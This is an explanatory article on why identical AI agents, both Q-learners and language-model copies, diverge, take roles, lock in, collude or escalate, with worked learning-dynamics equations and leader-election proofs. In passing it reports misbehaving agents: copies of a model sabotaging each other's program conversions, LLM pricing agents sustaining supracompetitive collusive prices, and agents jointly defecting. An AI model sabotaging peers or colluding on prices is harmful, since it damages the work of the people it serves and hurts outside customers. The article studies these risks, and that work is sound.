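# How small differences in reward or context make identical AI agents diverge, collude or escalate

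## Identical agents, small differences and the outcomes they can produce

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses what to do next in pursuit of some goal. Because an agent is software, its owner can easily copy it and run many copies at once, for example to set prices in a market or write code in a shared project. The copies often behave alike, but even if they start out the same, or nearly the same, they can settle into very different behaviour or begin to act together in ways that nobody intended. The cause is sometimes as small as a 1% higher reward for one copy, or a reworded sentence in the instructions that all of them receive.

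Four outcomes recur in the research. Copies can take different roles, as when one of two agents ends up always going first and the other always waiting. A population of copies can polarise, splitting into camps that agree internally but disagree with each other. Copies can collude, with or without an agreement, when their joint behaviour serves their own objectives but breaks a rule or works against outsiders. Rival copies can escalate, each answering the other's last move with a stronger one.

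### Two kinds of agent

Much of the theory comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. After each action, the agent receives a numerical reward. In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), the reward signal defines the agent's goal, while the value of a situation is the total reward the agent can expect from then on. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the aim as a policy that maximises the sum of expected rewards. An action can bring a high immediate reward but leave the agent in a situation of lower value. For example, a seller that halves its price may earn more this afternoon but less over the year if a rival also cuts its price.

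Q-learning is one of the simplest methods of this kind. A Q-learner keeps a number for each action, its Q-value, as a running estimate of how well that action pays. Kianercy and Galstyan (2011), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, give the update for an agent that faces the same choice every round:

new Q = old Q + α × (reward − old Q)

The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. If an action has a Q-value of 2.0 and now yields a reward of 3.0, and α is 0.1, the new Q-value is 2.1. The agent updates only the Q-value of the action it just took. Versions for more complex settings keep a separate Q-value for each action in each situation and add an estimate of future rewards to the current reward.

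A learner that always took the action with the highest Q-value could get stuck, since one unlucky early payoff might make it avoid a good action permanently. To prevent this, the learner sometimes tries actions with lower Q-values. Under the rule that Kianercy and Galstyan study, the probability of choosing an action is proportional to e^(Q/T), where T is the exploration temperature. The lower the temperature, the more a given difference in Q-values affects the learner's choices. If two actions have Q-values of 1.0 and 1.1, the learner picks the better one about 52% of the time at T = 1, 88% of the time at T = 0.05, and practically always at T = 0.01.

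A large language model is a neural network that has learned from a great deal of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Its weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, normally stay fixed while an agent uses the model, but the agent's context changes. The context consists of the prompt, private notes and memory, labels, and the messages and visible work of other agents. If such an agent raises its price after a rival does, it does so because the rival's new price is now in its context. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), which reports experiments by the AI company Anthropic with copies of its own Claude models, names only three things that distinguish one agent from another. These are its context, the underlying model, and the scaffolding, which is the software that feeds the model and carries out its actions.

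"Identical" means something slightly different for Q-learners and language-model agents. Two Q-learners are identical if they have the same update rule, learning rate and temperature and start from the same Q-values. After a round of random choices their Q-values will usually differ, and from then on only the rule is the same. Two language-model agents are identical if they run on the same weights with the same instructions, apart from whatever difference is under study. Their weights stay the same while their contexts diverge, so a researcher can in principle read every difference that develops between them.

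Such copies can behave very similarly. Anthropic found that when 30 agents running on the same model came online together to build a game, 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in the shared code) named "mvp-game-loop". In a writers' workshop with no guidance on subject, several agents in several runs gave their first story the same title. When all agents behave the same way, they are in the symmetric state. The other 12 game-building agents did something else, so something must have caused them to differ.

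### Where the first differences come from

The most common source of divergence is random sampling. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software then draws one. Two copies with the same context can draw different tokens, and their contexts differ from then on. Q-learners diverge similarly. If one happens to try action B first, only that agent updates its estimate of B.

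A language model's output can vary because of rounding even at a sampling temperature of zero, when the software always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding). Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 hardware set-ups, which differed in the type and number of graphics processors and in batch size (the number of requests processed together). With 16-bit numbers, the accuracy of one small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the set-ups, and the length of its answers had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. With 32-bit numbers,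 both standard deviations fell to zero on that test.

In one of the researchers' examples, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run, rounding shifted these to 46.64% and 46.65%, making "have" the more likely word, and the two answers differed from that point on. Models that do not write out long reasoning were much steadier. On the same problems, the answers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct varied in length by about 120 tokens. The comparison slightly overstates their steadiness, because the researchers capped their output at 2,048 tokens, against 32,768 for the reasoning models.

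*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes differences in a model's answers to the same prompt to changes in server load. Other users' requests change the batch size, which changes the order of additions and can alter the answer. The article disputes part of the usual explanation, in which many engineers blame the unpredictable order in which parallel processor cores finish their work. It points out that the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on the same data, gives the same result to the last bit. Thinking Machines ran one prompt 1,000 times and got 80 different completions. After it rewrote the calculations to be independent of batch size, all 1,000 completions were the same.

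*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that rounding has a negligible effect on probabilities near 0 or 1 and a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. Rounding can therefore change a copy's choice when the options were already close, but it does not push the copy into very unlikely behaviour.

The remaining sources of difference are easier to see, and designers often introduce them on purpose. If agents move in turn, the later one has a different context because it sees what the earlier one did. An agent may hold a private note or a memory of past encounters that its copies lack. It usually has a name or label, even if only "agent 1", which other agents can treat as information. If the agents learn from reward, a coefficient in the reward formula, such as the weight on speed, may be 1.00 for one copy and 1.01 for another, and learning can then widen the difference between the copies.

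### Four games

The effect of a small difference depends on how each agent's gains, which game theory calls payoffs, vary with the other's choice. The table gives one agent's payoffs in three small games. All three are symmetric, so swapping the two choices gives the other agent's payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, A stands for cooperating and B for defecting.

| Own choice | Other's choice | Coordination game | Anti-coordination game | Prisoner's dilemma |
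|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| A | B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | A | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| B | B | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is an outcome from which no agent could do better by changing its own choice alone. In a coordination game, agents gain by choosing the same thing, like drivers who must all keep to the same side of the road. A–A and B–B are both equilibria, and here the payoffs favour neither. In an anti-coordination game, agents gain by choosing different things, like two cars at a narrow bridge, where one must go and one must wait. The equilibria A–B and B–A therefore require two identical agents to behave differently. Kianercy and Galstyan count three equilibria in games of this type. The third, in which both agents choose at random, is the only symmetric one. With the payoffs in the table, each agent chooses A half the time and B half the time, so they clash half the time,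 and they need some difference between them, however small, to do better.

The prisoner's dilemma has a single equilibrium, which is worse for both agents than cooperating. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), defecting alone must have the highest payoff, followed by mutual cooperation, mutual defection and cooperating alone (5, 3, 1 and 0 in the table). Defecting gives an agent a higher payoff whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1 instead of 3. Repeating the game gives agents a way to avoid this outcome, since each can use its next move to reward or punish the other's last one.

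Some decision theorists have argued that an agent facing a close enough copy of itself should cooperate even in a single-round game, because the copy will probably make the same choice. Douglas Hofstadter called this idea superrationality, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, reviews it. But identical agents don't always cooperate. In Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the agents could talk to one another, they all settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's rewards.

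Bertrand competition, in which sellers compete on price, resembles a prisoner's dilemma with many possible moves. Suppose two sellers each pay 10 per unit for the same product, and 100 customers each buy one unit from whichever seller is cheaper. If both charge 20, each sells 50 units and makes a profit of 500. If one drops its price to 19, it gets all 100 customers and makes 900. The other then has reason to charge 18, and the undercutting continues until the price is at or just above 10. At this competitive price, neither seller can gain by changing its own price in a single round. If the products differ, so that the more expensive seller keeps some customers, the competitive price is further above cost.

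*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) uses this price as the benchmark for language-model sellers. Prices significantly above it are supracompetitive, and the most the sellers could earn together is what a monopolist running both firms would earn. The paper defines algorithmic collusion broadly, as learning algorithms producing supracompetitive outcomes without humans designing them to do so, whether or not the agents communicate.

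### Differences between agents and differences between runs

Suppose two copies of a scheduling agent book slots at one loading dock. On Monday, one copy has an extra line in its notes about its lorry carrying ice cream. This is a difference between agents within one run, and its effect shows in who gets the early slot. On Tuesday, neither copy has the extra line, but somebody has changed the instruction for both from "book a slot" to "book a slot promptly". The copies are now identical, and the new wording is a difference between runs, so its effect shows only when Tuesday is compared with days on the old wording. Perhaps both agents now try to book the first slot and collide.

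A difference between agents breaks the symmetry between copies. This can hurt them in a coordination game, where they do best by choosing the same action, and help them in an anti-coordination game, where they do best by choosing different ones. A difference between runs keeps the copies symmetric and shifts the behavior of the whole group. For example, Fish and colleagues compared two instruction texts that differed only in the last few lines of the opening paragraph. One text consistently led to higher prices, without giving either seller an advantage over the other.

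A chance draw in sampling can separate two agents within a run, while other technical accidents affect every agent at once. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that cloud providers may silently put a new version of a model behind the same name. Every copy then changes together, and this week's runs no longer match last week's. Sampling and rounding also make runs differ even when the wording is the same, so one run with each wording proves very little. Yuan and colleagues recommend repeated runs and error bars even for ordinary tests of a single model, and the case for them is stronger where several agents react to one another.

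### Where the subject sits among multi-agent risks

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of multi-agent systems by the agents' objectives and by whether people want the agents to cooperate. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same objective fail to align their behaviour. Conflict, which they define broadly, occurs when agents with different but overlapping objectives reach an outcome that could have been better for one of them without being worse for another. Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, such as sellers working together to keep prices high.

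Identical agents can miscoordinate, conflict or collude, because agents with the same instructions don't necessarily share a goal. Two agents on a team that win or lose together have identical objectives. Objectives are only symmetric when two agents compete for a single prize, or when two copies of a pricing agent each maximise their own firm's profit. Copies that cannot divide up the roles in a joint task miscoordinate. Escalation is a form of conflict. When Anthropic assigned three copies of a model to convert one program, each into a different programming language, the copies began to sabotage each other's work. A split into opposing camps may be miscoordination or conflict, depending on whether the camps share a goal.

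In a small experiment by Hammond and colleagues, two agents with the same goal usually failed at it after they were trained on different driving rules. The agents, built on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, had to make way for emergency vehicles in simulated traffic. Without special training, they failed in 2 of 40 simulations. The researchers then trained one on American rules, under which drivers pull over to the right, and the other on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. The pair failed in 31 of 40. The training changed the agents' weights, so they were no longer strictly identical, though a line in each agent's prompt about which side to use might well have had the same effect.

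The report also lists seven risk factors that can lead to these failures. One is network effects, which include the danger that many agents share the same flaws because they run on a few underlying models. Another, destabilising dynamics, is the most relevant to how small differences grow. Agents that adapt to one another can produce feedback loops, endless cycles, abrupt shifts in the behaviour of the whole system, and chaos, in which tiny differences at the start lead to entirely different courses. Hammond and colleagues knew of no chaotic dynamics in the frontier systems of early 2025. Feedback loops require much less, and can arise even when weights are fixed, because one language-model agent's output becomes part of another's context.

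A single Q-learner in a stable environment will, under modest conditions, learn the best policy. Several learning together may cycle forever, because each is adapting to others that are also changing. Exploration can prevent this. In a continuous-time model of two Q-learners with two actions each, Kianercy and Galstyan show that the pair always settles at a fixed point when the exploration temperature is above zero. Coordination and anti-coordination games can have several fixed points, however, and which one the pair reaches can depend on where it started.

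## How learning turns a tiny difference into a large one

Two Q-learners that start out almost identical may grow more alike or drift apart, depending on the game they play and how much they explore. Kianercy and Galstyan's model gives the speed of both processes. It can be used to calculate how long a difference of a given size takes to matter, and how large a later difference must be to undo the result. Unless a source is named, the numerical examples in this section are calculated from the model's equations, not taken from experiments.

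### From Q-values to a single equation

The model assumes that each agent acts many times between updates, so that luck averages out. The update rule from the previous section then applies to both Q-values at every step, with the average rewards r_A and r_B in place of single rewards:

change in Q_A = α × (r_A − Q_A)

change in Q_B = α × (r_B − Q_B)

An agent's behaviour is easiest to follow through its log-odds, u = ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is its probability of choosing A. The log-odds are 0 when p is 50%, about 1 when p is 73%, about 3 when p is 95% and about −3 when p is 5%. Under the e^(Q/T) choice rule, known as softmax, the log-odds are simply (Q_A − Q_B) / T. Subtracting the second equation from the first and dividing by T therefore gives the change in u per learning step, which is (α/T) × [(r_A − r_B) − T u]. If one unit of time is T/α learning steps, the factor in front disappears:

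du/dt = (r_A − r_B) − T u

The first term makes the agent more likely to choose the action with the higher reward. The second pushes it back towards choosing at random, more strongly at a higher exploration temperature. With α = 0.01 and T = 0.3, one time unit is 30 learning steps.

A learner on its own responds only slightly to a small difference in reward. Its log-odds of choosing A settle at u = (r_A − r_B) / T. If A gives a reward of 1.01 and B gives 1.00, then at T = 0.3 the learner eventually chooses A 50.8% of the time. But with a second learner, each agent's rewards depend on what the other does, so a slight preference in one agent changes the rewards the other gets from its actions.

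### When the agents gain by choosing differently

Take the anti-coordination game from the previous section, which pays each agent 1 if the two choose differently and 0 otherwise. If the other agent chooses A with probability q, then A pays 1 − q on average and B pays q, so r_A − r_B = 1 − 2q. Write v for the other agent's log-odds. As long as q is close to 50%, 1 − 2q is close to −v/2, and the two agents follow

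du/dt = −v/2 − T u

dv/dt = −u/2 − T v

Subtracting one equation from the other gives the gap between the agents, and adding them gives their common drift, meaning any lean that they share:

d(u − v)/dt = (1/2 − T) × (u − v)

d(u + v)/dt = −(1/2 + T) × (u + v)

The common drift always dies out, because if both agents lean towards A, both do better with B and turn back. The gap between them can grow. If the first agent leans slightly towards A, the second earns a little more from B, and as the second moves towards B, A becomes still better for the first. Exploration counteracts this loop, so the gap grows only if T is below 1/2.

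At T = 0.3 the gap grows at a rate of 0.2, so it doubles about every 3.5 time units. A gap of 0.001 takes 35 time units to grow to about 1, and a gap of 0.000001 takes 69. Making the copies a thousand times more alike only doubles the time they take to separate. The growth slows as the probabilities approach their limits, and the agents settle with one choosing A 95% of the time and the other 5%. They then choose differently in 91% of rounds instead of half.

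At T = 0.6, the gap shrinks instead, from one in a thousand to one in a million after 69 time units, and both agents end up choosing at random. The table shows how sharply the outcome changes with temperature.

| T | Growth rate of the gap | Time units for a tiny gap to grow 1,000-fold | The same in learning steps, if α = 0.01 | Final probabilities of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 17 | 170 | over 99.9% and under 0.1% |
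| 0.2 | 0.30 | 23 | 460 | 99% and 1% |
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 35 | 1,040 | 95% and 5% |
| 0.4 | 0.10 | 69 | 2,760 | 86% and 14% |
| 0.49 | 0.01 | 691 | 33,800 | 62% and 38% |
| 0.6 | −0.10 | never | never | 50% and 50% |

If the two agents start exactly equal and nothing random happens to them, they stay equal at any temperature, because both follow the same equation from the same starting point. The symmetric state is a fixed point, a pair of probabilities that learning no longer changes. Below T = 1/2, however, it is unstable, so a small difference between the agents grows.

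Real Q-learners leave this balanced state almost at once. Suppose both start with Q-values of zero and a learning rate α of 0.1. Their Q-values stay at zero until they first choose different actions, because matching choices earn nothing. Each agent then raises the Q-value of its own action to 0.1, which at temperature T = 0.3 opens a gap of 0.67 between their log-odds. Luck in the first few rounds therefore largely decides who takes which role. An initial gap as small as one in a million can decide the roles only if the learning rate is so low that chance hardly moves the agents.

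A lasting difference in reward has much the same effect as a difference in starting point. Suppose the first agent receives 1.01 instead of 1 when it chooses A and the other chooses B. At the symmetric state, this adds a steady push of 0.005 towards A. At T = 0.3, feedback enlarges the push, and after about 19 time units the first agent is clearly moving into the A role. It eventually chooses A about 95% of the time, compared with 50.8% for a lone learner given the same 1% difference.

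The 1% reward difference doesn't always decide which agent gets the A role, because other early differences between the agents also matter. If the second agent starts out more inclined to A by 0.025 in log-odds, or about 0.6 percentage points, the two effects cancel. With any larger head start, the second agent gets the A role despite its lower reward. With α = 0.1, a single lucky round has many times the effect of the 1% difference. A small reward difference therefore decides the roles reliably only when learning is slow enough to average out the luck.

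Once the roles have settled the other way, the first agent's reward for being alone on A has to rise from 1 to about 4.5 before that agent takes A back. It now chooses A only 5% of the time, and the other agent nearly always chooses A, so the first agent rarely gets the higher reward.

### When the agents gain by choosing the same thing

Now let both agents receive 1 for matching on B and 1 + e for matching on A, with nothing for a mismatch. The bonus e is the same for both agents, so it is a difference between runs. In this game r_A − r_B = (2 + e)q − 1, and near the symmetric state, for small e, the two equations become

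du/dt = e/2 + v/2 − T u

dv/dt = e/2 + u/2 − T v

The sign in front of the other agent's log-odds has changed, which swaps the behavior of the gap between the agents and their average log-odds. The gap now shrinks at a rate of 1/2 + T, while the average grows at a rate of 1/2 − T, with a constant push of e/2. At T = 0.3, a difference between the agents falls to a thousandth of its size in about 9 time units. With a shared bonus of e = 0.001, both agents reach log-odds of about 1 after about 30 time units, and then settle on A about 95% of the time.

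A 0.1% change in one reward can therefore determine the outcome for both agents, provided they start very close to indifference. If both initially lean towards B by more than 0.0025 in log-odds (less than a tenth of a percentage point in probability), they settle on B despite the bonus.

After that, the bonus has little effect. When both agents choose B about 95% of the time, an agent that tries A matches its partner in only one round out of twenty, so even a large bonus adds little to its average reward. At e = 1.3, when matching on A gives more than twice the reward of matching on B, the two still choose B 92% of the time. The B outcome stops being a fixed point only when e exceeds about 1.4, and the pair then moves to A. If the designer then withdraws the bonus, the pair stays on A. In this example of lock-in, the bonus needed to reverse the outcome is about 1,400 times the one that was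 enough to select it.

### The critical temperature and the cusp

In both games, the behaviour changes at the critical temperature, T = 1/2. Above it there is one fixed point, where both agents choose at random or very nearly so. Below it there are three fixed points, and the middle one is unstable.

The value 1/2 depends on these payoffs. Kianercy and Galstyan give a general condition using one number for each agent, a and c. In a coordination game, a is the sum of what the first agent gains by matching the other on A and on B, divided by its temperature, and c is the same for the second agent. When the temperatures are equal, several fixed points can exist only if a × c is at least 16. In the game with e = 0, both numbers are 2/T, so T can be at most 1/2. The anti-coordination game has the same limit because a and c are both −2/T.

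The size of the rewards therefore matters as well as their ratio. Doubling every payoff doubles the critical temperature to 1. Yang, Piliouras and Basanta (2018) use this in *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* to analyse a flat tax, which reduces all payoffs in proportion and so affects learning in the same way as a higher temperature. In the anti-coordination game at T = 0.3, a 50% tax acts like a rise to T = 0.6, and the division into roles disappears. A designer who rescales all the agents' rewards, perhaps only for more convenient numbers, can have the same effect without intending it.

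The change at the critical temperature can be gradual or sudden. When neither action has an advantage, the fixed points move apart smoothly as T falls. The table shows an early stage of this at T = 0.49, where they are at 62% and 38%. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) derives the same kind of transition, called a supercritical pitchfork bifurcation, for a related learning rule. In most coordination games, however, one action has some advantage, and Kianercy and Galstyan find that the change in these games is sudden.

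In the coordination game with e = 0.25, a tiny rise in the temperature T can abruptly change what the agents choose. Suppose the pair has settled on B at a low T, and T then rises slowly. The agents choose A more and more often, up to about 23% of the time, as T approaches a value just under 0.4. At that value, the B fixed point meets the unstable one and both vanish. Any further rise in T, however small, sends the agents to the only remaining fixed point, where they choose A about 94% of the time.

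The bonus needed to dislodge a settled pair falls sharply as temperature rises. It is about 9 at T = 0.2, 1.4 at T = 0.3, 0.25 at T = 0.4 and 0.07 at T = 0.45, and it reaches zero at T = 0.5. On a chart of T against e, the combinations with three fixed points form a wedge, called a cusp, that narrows to a point at T = 0.5 and e = 0. The pair's history makes a lasting difference only inside the wedge, because outside it the current payoffs and temperature alone determine the outcome.

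*Hysteresis effects of changing parameters of noncooperative games* (2010) points out that near the edge of the wedge, a little outside noise in a parameter may push players over, and slowly restoring the old parameters might not bring them back. The paper suggests that society may be wise to stay away from the edges, even if that somewhat lowers the total payoff.

### Raising exploration and lowering it again

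A temporary rise in temperature can also free a pair from lock-in. In the earlier example, two agents settled on B at T = 0.3, with a bonus of only 0.001 for matching on A. Raising T to 0.6 leaves a single fixed point, where the agents choose A very slightly more often than B. If T stays at 0.6 for roughly 50 time units and then returns to 0.3, the agents start again from almost equal probabilities, and the bonus leads them to A. If T comes down much sooner, they still favor B enough to return to it.

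Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, analyse what happens in two-action coordination games when agents explore and then stop. They show that if both agents prefer the same outcome, enough exploration followed by a return to none leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium, wherever the agents began and even if only one of them explores. In a symmetric game, this is the equilibrium whose action earns a higher average reward against an opponent who chooses either action with equal probability.

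The risk-dominant equilibrium can be the worse one. In one of their examples, a stag hunt, both agents get 3 if they both take the first action and 1.5 if they both take the second. If only one takes the first action, it gets 0 and the other gets 2. Against an opponent equally likely to take either action, the first action earns 1.5 on average and the second earns 1.75, so the second is risk-dominant. Two agents that have settled on the outcome worth 3 each will therefore lose half their reward if one of them explores heavily for a while. In another example, the better outcome is also risk-dominant, so the same burst of exploration can only help.

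Leonardos and Piliouras prove that for any factor, however large, there is a game in which temporary exploration multiplies every agent's reward by at least that much, and another in which it divides it by as much. They also simulated a game between two agents with ten actions each, starting runs near each of the 100 combinations of actions. Before exploration, the runs settled at various outcomes. After exploration went from low to high and back to low, they all ended at the same outcome, which in this case was the best.

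The result is less predictable if the agents want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, as in the game Battle of the Sexes. Leonardos and Piliouras show two simulations that differ only in the second agent's exploration schedule, and the agents reach a different equilibrium in each. The timing of exploration, as well as its intensity, can therefore determine the outcome.

Yang and colleagues treat this as a tool for designers and call it a hysteresis mechanism. Hysteresis means that a system's state depends on its past as well as its current settings. In their example, the first agent gets 10 when both agents choose the first action and 5 when both choose the second, while the second agent gets 2 and 4. The first agent starts at a temperature of about 1 and the second at 2, and the first agent chooses the first action 5% of the time. The designer raises only the first agent's temperature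 until a single fixed point remains, then lowers it to 1 again. The settings are then the same as at the start, but the first agent now chooses the first action 99.7% of the time instead of 5%.

The direction of this switch depends on the second agent's temperature. Yang and colleagues give a formula for the temperature at which the direction reverses, about 1.44 with these payoffs. Below that temperature, the second agent explores less and its own preference prevails, so the same procedure ends with both agents on the second action.

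The improvement lasts after the intervention ends, so this method takes fewer resources than continually rewarding agents for behaving differently. However, it cannot reach every equilibrium. Yang and colleagues prove that a designer can steer the pair to whichever of the two equilibria has the higher total payoff, unless both agents would lose more by deviating from the other equilibrium.

All of this assumes the softmax rule. *Logarithmic Tracing and Equilibrium Selection in Asymmetric Coordination Games* (Dong and Zhang, 2026) studies agents that begin at random and gradually give more weight to payoffs, but with a logarithmic penalty on extreme probabilities in place of softmax. For two agents, the selected outcome is the one with the largest sum of the square roots of their payoffs. If one outcome gives the agents payoffs of 10 and 1, and another gives them 4 each, the square-root rule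 selects the first (4.16 against 4), whereas the second is risk-dominant. The form of exploration therefore helps determine which small advantage wins.

### Games and learners that the two-agent model leaves out

In some games, a small difference cannot grow into a large one. In matching pennies, one agent wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. Kianercy and Galstyan show that, for any positive temperature, this game has one fixed point, where both agents choose each option 50% of the time. If the first agent leans towards A, the second moves away from A, and the first then follows. These swings get smaller, and both agents approach 50%. The prisoner's dilemma also has a single fixed point in this model, so identical learners with equal temperatures end up behaving alike whatever their starting probabilities.

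If one agent has an action that is always better while the other wants to coordinate, the game has one Nash equilibrium. Kianercy and Galstyan find that learning can still have three fixed points when the agents' temperatures differ, though the extra two exist only over a middle range of the first agent's temperature. A single equilibrium therefore does not rule out lock-in when the copies explore at different rates.

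A more serious objection to the averaging is that the model moves both Q-values at every step, while an ordinary Q-learner updates only the action it has just taken. In the anti-coordination game, this matters little near the symmetric state, provided the agents look only at immediate rewards. Each action gets half the updates, so the same changes take twice as many steps, but the critical temperature stays at 1/2. Away from that state, an action the agent rarely takes can keep an outdated Q-value for a very long time.

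Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, show how far the averaged equations can differ from an actual run in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs from the previous section. They used T = 1, α = 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.8, so the learner adds 80% of its best current Q-value to each reward as an estimate of the future. The averaged equations predict that the pair settles within a few hundred steps. In one actual run, the agents started with 90% and 70% probabilities of cooperating, and for about two million steps they appeared to have learned to cooperate. Then cooperation collapsed, and their behaviour eventually began to oscillate indefinitely.

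The cause is the lag in updating. While an agent mostly defects, its Q-value for defecting keeps up with the other agent's behaviour but its Q-value for cooperating does not, so it responds to conditions that have already changed. Goll and colleagues built a corrected model that includes this lag. At T = 1, the model has a stable fixed point if the discount factor is below about 0.75. Between about 0.75 and 0.95, two agents with exactly equal starting probabilities still converge to the fixed point, where each cooperates about 23% of the time, but any difference between them makes them oscillate endlessly. A tiny difference can therefore matter even in a game where the simpler equations predict that it will fade. With a discount factor of zero, as in the worked examples above, Goll and colleagues' simulated learners did eventually settle around the fixed point that the simpler equations predict.

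Agents that remember past moves can reach more outcomes, and this also applies to the pricing algorithms in a later section. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026) examines learners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma that can settle either on constant defection or on grim trigger, which means cooperating until the other defects and then never again. The speed at which the agents revise their policies affects how often learning reaches each equilibrium, but not which equilibria exist. Slower revision favours cooperation in some parameter settings and defection in others. According to the paper, exact calculations of this kind are still scarce for learners whose choices depend on a changing situation.

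Groups of more than two agents may need more exploration to reach a fixed point at all. *Convergence and Connectivity* (2025) simulated Q-learners playing against their neighbours on random networks and found that they had to explore more for learning to converge when they had more neighbours. Larger teams also need some asymmetry to take on roles, and *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that removing the agents' identifiers made their policies symmetric.

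The number of agents can determine whether the symmetric state is stable. *Learning Dynamics of the Influencer's Game in Resource Landscapes* (Lovett and Fu, 2026) analyses identical players who each choose a position and compete for the resources around it, like job seekers choosing which skills to develop. Under fairly general conditions, any shift the players make together dies out, so they can leave the symmetric state only by separating, as in the anti-coordination game. Two players always return to the same position after a small disturbance. Three or more separate if each player's reach is narrow enough compared with the spread of the resources. When reach follows a bell curve, it must be below 71% of that spread for three players to separate, and this limit approaches 100% as the number of players grows. Below the limit, six players with identical settings formed different clusters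 depending on where they started. Lovett and Fu found the same sequence of outcomes with independent Q-learners that observed only part of their surroundings.

Language-model agents have no Q-values, so these equations don't apply to them directly, but small differences can still grow through the agents' contexts. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) derives a comparable threshold for a simplified model of a population of these agents, in which each agent adjusts its beliefs towards messages sampled from others. Near the symmetric state, small asymmetries grow if the sampling temperature is below 1 and shrink if it is above 1.

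## How copies take different roles, and what happens when they cannot

In the previous section's equations, two learners that start exactly equal stay equal forever if there is no randomness, even in a game where both would gain by taking different roles. The same problem arises when a network of identical processors has to choose one as leader. Angluin (1980), in *Local and Global Properties in Networks of Processors*, proved that no deterministic program can be relied on to make that choice. Her argument also applies to AI agents that run the same program on the same inputs.

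### Why identical processors cannot choose a leader

Four processors are arranged in a ring, and each can send messages to the next. They run the same program, have no names and start in the same state. Because the program is deterministic, a processor's current state and the message it has just received determine what it does next. In the first step, all four therefore move to the same new state and send the same message. Each then receives the same message, so they are still in the same state after the second step and every later one. If one processor marks itself as leader, the other three do so in the same step, so the ring ends up with either four leaders or none.

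Some differences between the processors don't help them choose a single leader. Angluin's version of the argument, as Itai and Rodeh describe it in *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*, requires only that processors on opposite sides of the ring be in the same state. If the four processors start with the inputs 5, 7, 5 and 7, each differs from its neighbours, but if one declares itself leader, the processor opposite it, which has the same input, does too.

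Irregular timing doesn't reliably separate identical processors either. Fokkink's *Leader Election for Anonymous Networks* states the theorem for networks without a common clock, where one processor may act before another. A lucky order of events could separate them, but a reliable program has to work for every order. In one possible order, the processors take the same step in turn, and after each round all four are back in matching states.

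The proof applies to any set of roles, such as crossing a narrow bridge first or second. Two language-model agents nearly meet its conditions if they have the same prompt, the same view of their surroundings and greedy decoding. Only the rounding errors described earlier might make them act differently.

### Identifiers, private randomness and musical chairs

Unique serial numbers remove the obstacle. The processors pass their numbers round the ring, and the one with the highest number becomes leader. Every processor's program must also contain this rule.

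Processors without names can use chance instead. Itai and Rodeh give each one its own random number generator. In every round, each of the *a* processors still in the running becomes a candidate with probability 1/*a*, and the candidates send tokens round the ring so that every processor can count the candidates. A sole candidate becomes leader. If there are several, only they go on to the next round, and if there are none, all *a* processors try again. Two processors need two rounds on average, and the average approaches only 2.44 in very large rings. An unlucky run can last for any length of time, although very long runs are extremely improbable.

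Musical chairs is a simpler rule that needs no messages. *Symmetry Breaking over Multiway Channels* (Zhang, Combes and Yang, 2026) describes it for players who repeatedly choose among several options and get nothing if another player chooses the same one. Each player picks at random until it gets a reward, then keeps that option for good, because a reward means that nobody else chose it in that round. If a lone player is always rewarded, two players with two options need two rounds on average to settle on different ones, and the chance that they still clash after ten rounds is about one in a thousand. Three players with three options need 3.75 rounds on average, because the last players to settle often pick options that others already hold.

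The random choices have to be private. Zhang and colleagues, who give copies of one AI model with the same starting prompt as an example of such players, point out that a random number visible to everyone leaves the symmetry intact. All the copies respond to it in the same way. The players must also be able to tell when they have chosen the same option. If a shared option sometimes gives a reward, a single reward doesn't prove that a player is alone, so the player needs evidence from many rounds. If a shared option gives a reward exactly as often as an unshared one, and the players have no other way to communicate, they cannot separate reliably.

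### Teams that share one network

Designers of cooperative learning systems often train a single neural network and give every agent a copy. This makes training faster, because each agent's experience improves the policy they all use, but it also recreates Angluin's problem. Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026), in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, demonstrate this with the XOR game, a single-round version of the anti-coordination game from the earlier sections. They prove that when identical agents each draw a random number and announce it, their chance of solving the game is exactly the chance that their numbers differ. Two agents succeed half the time with one random bit each, and 99.9% of the time with ten.

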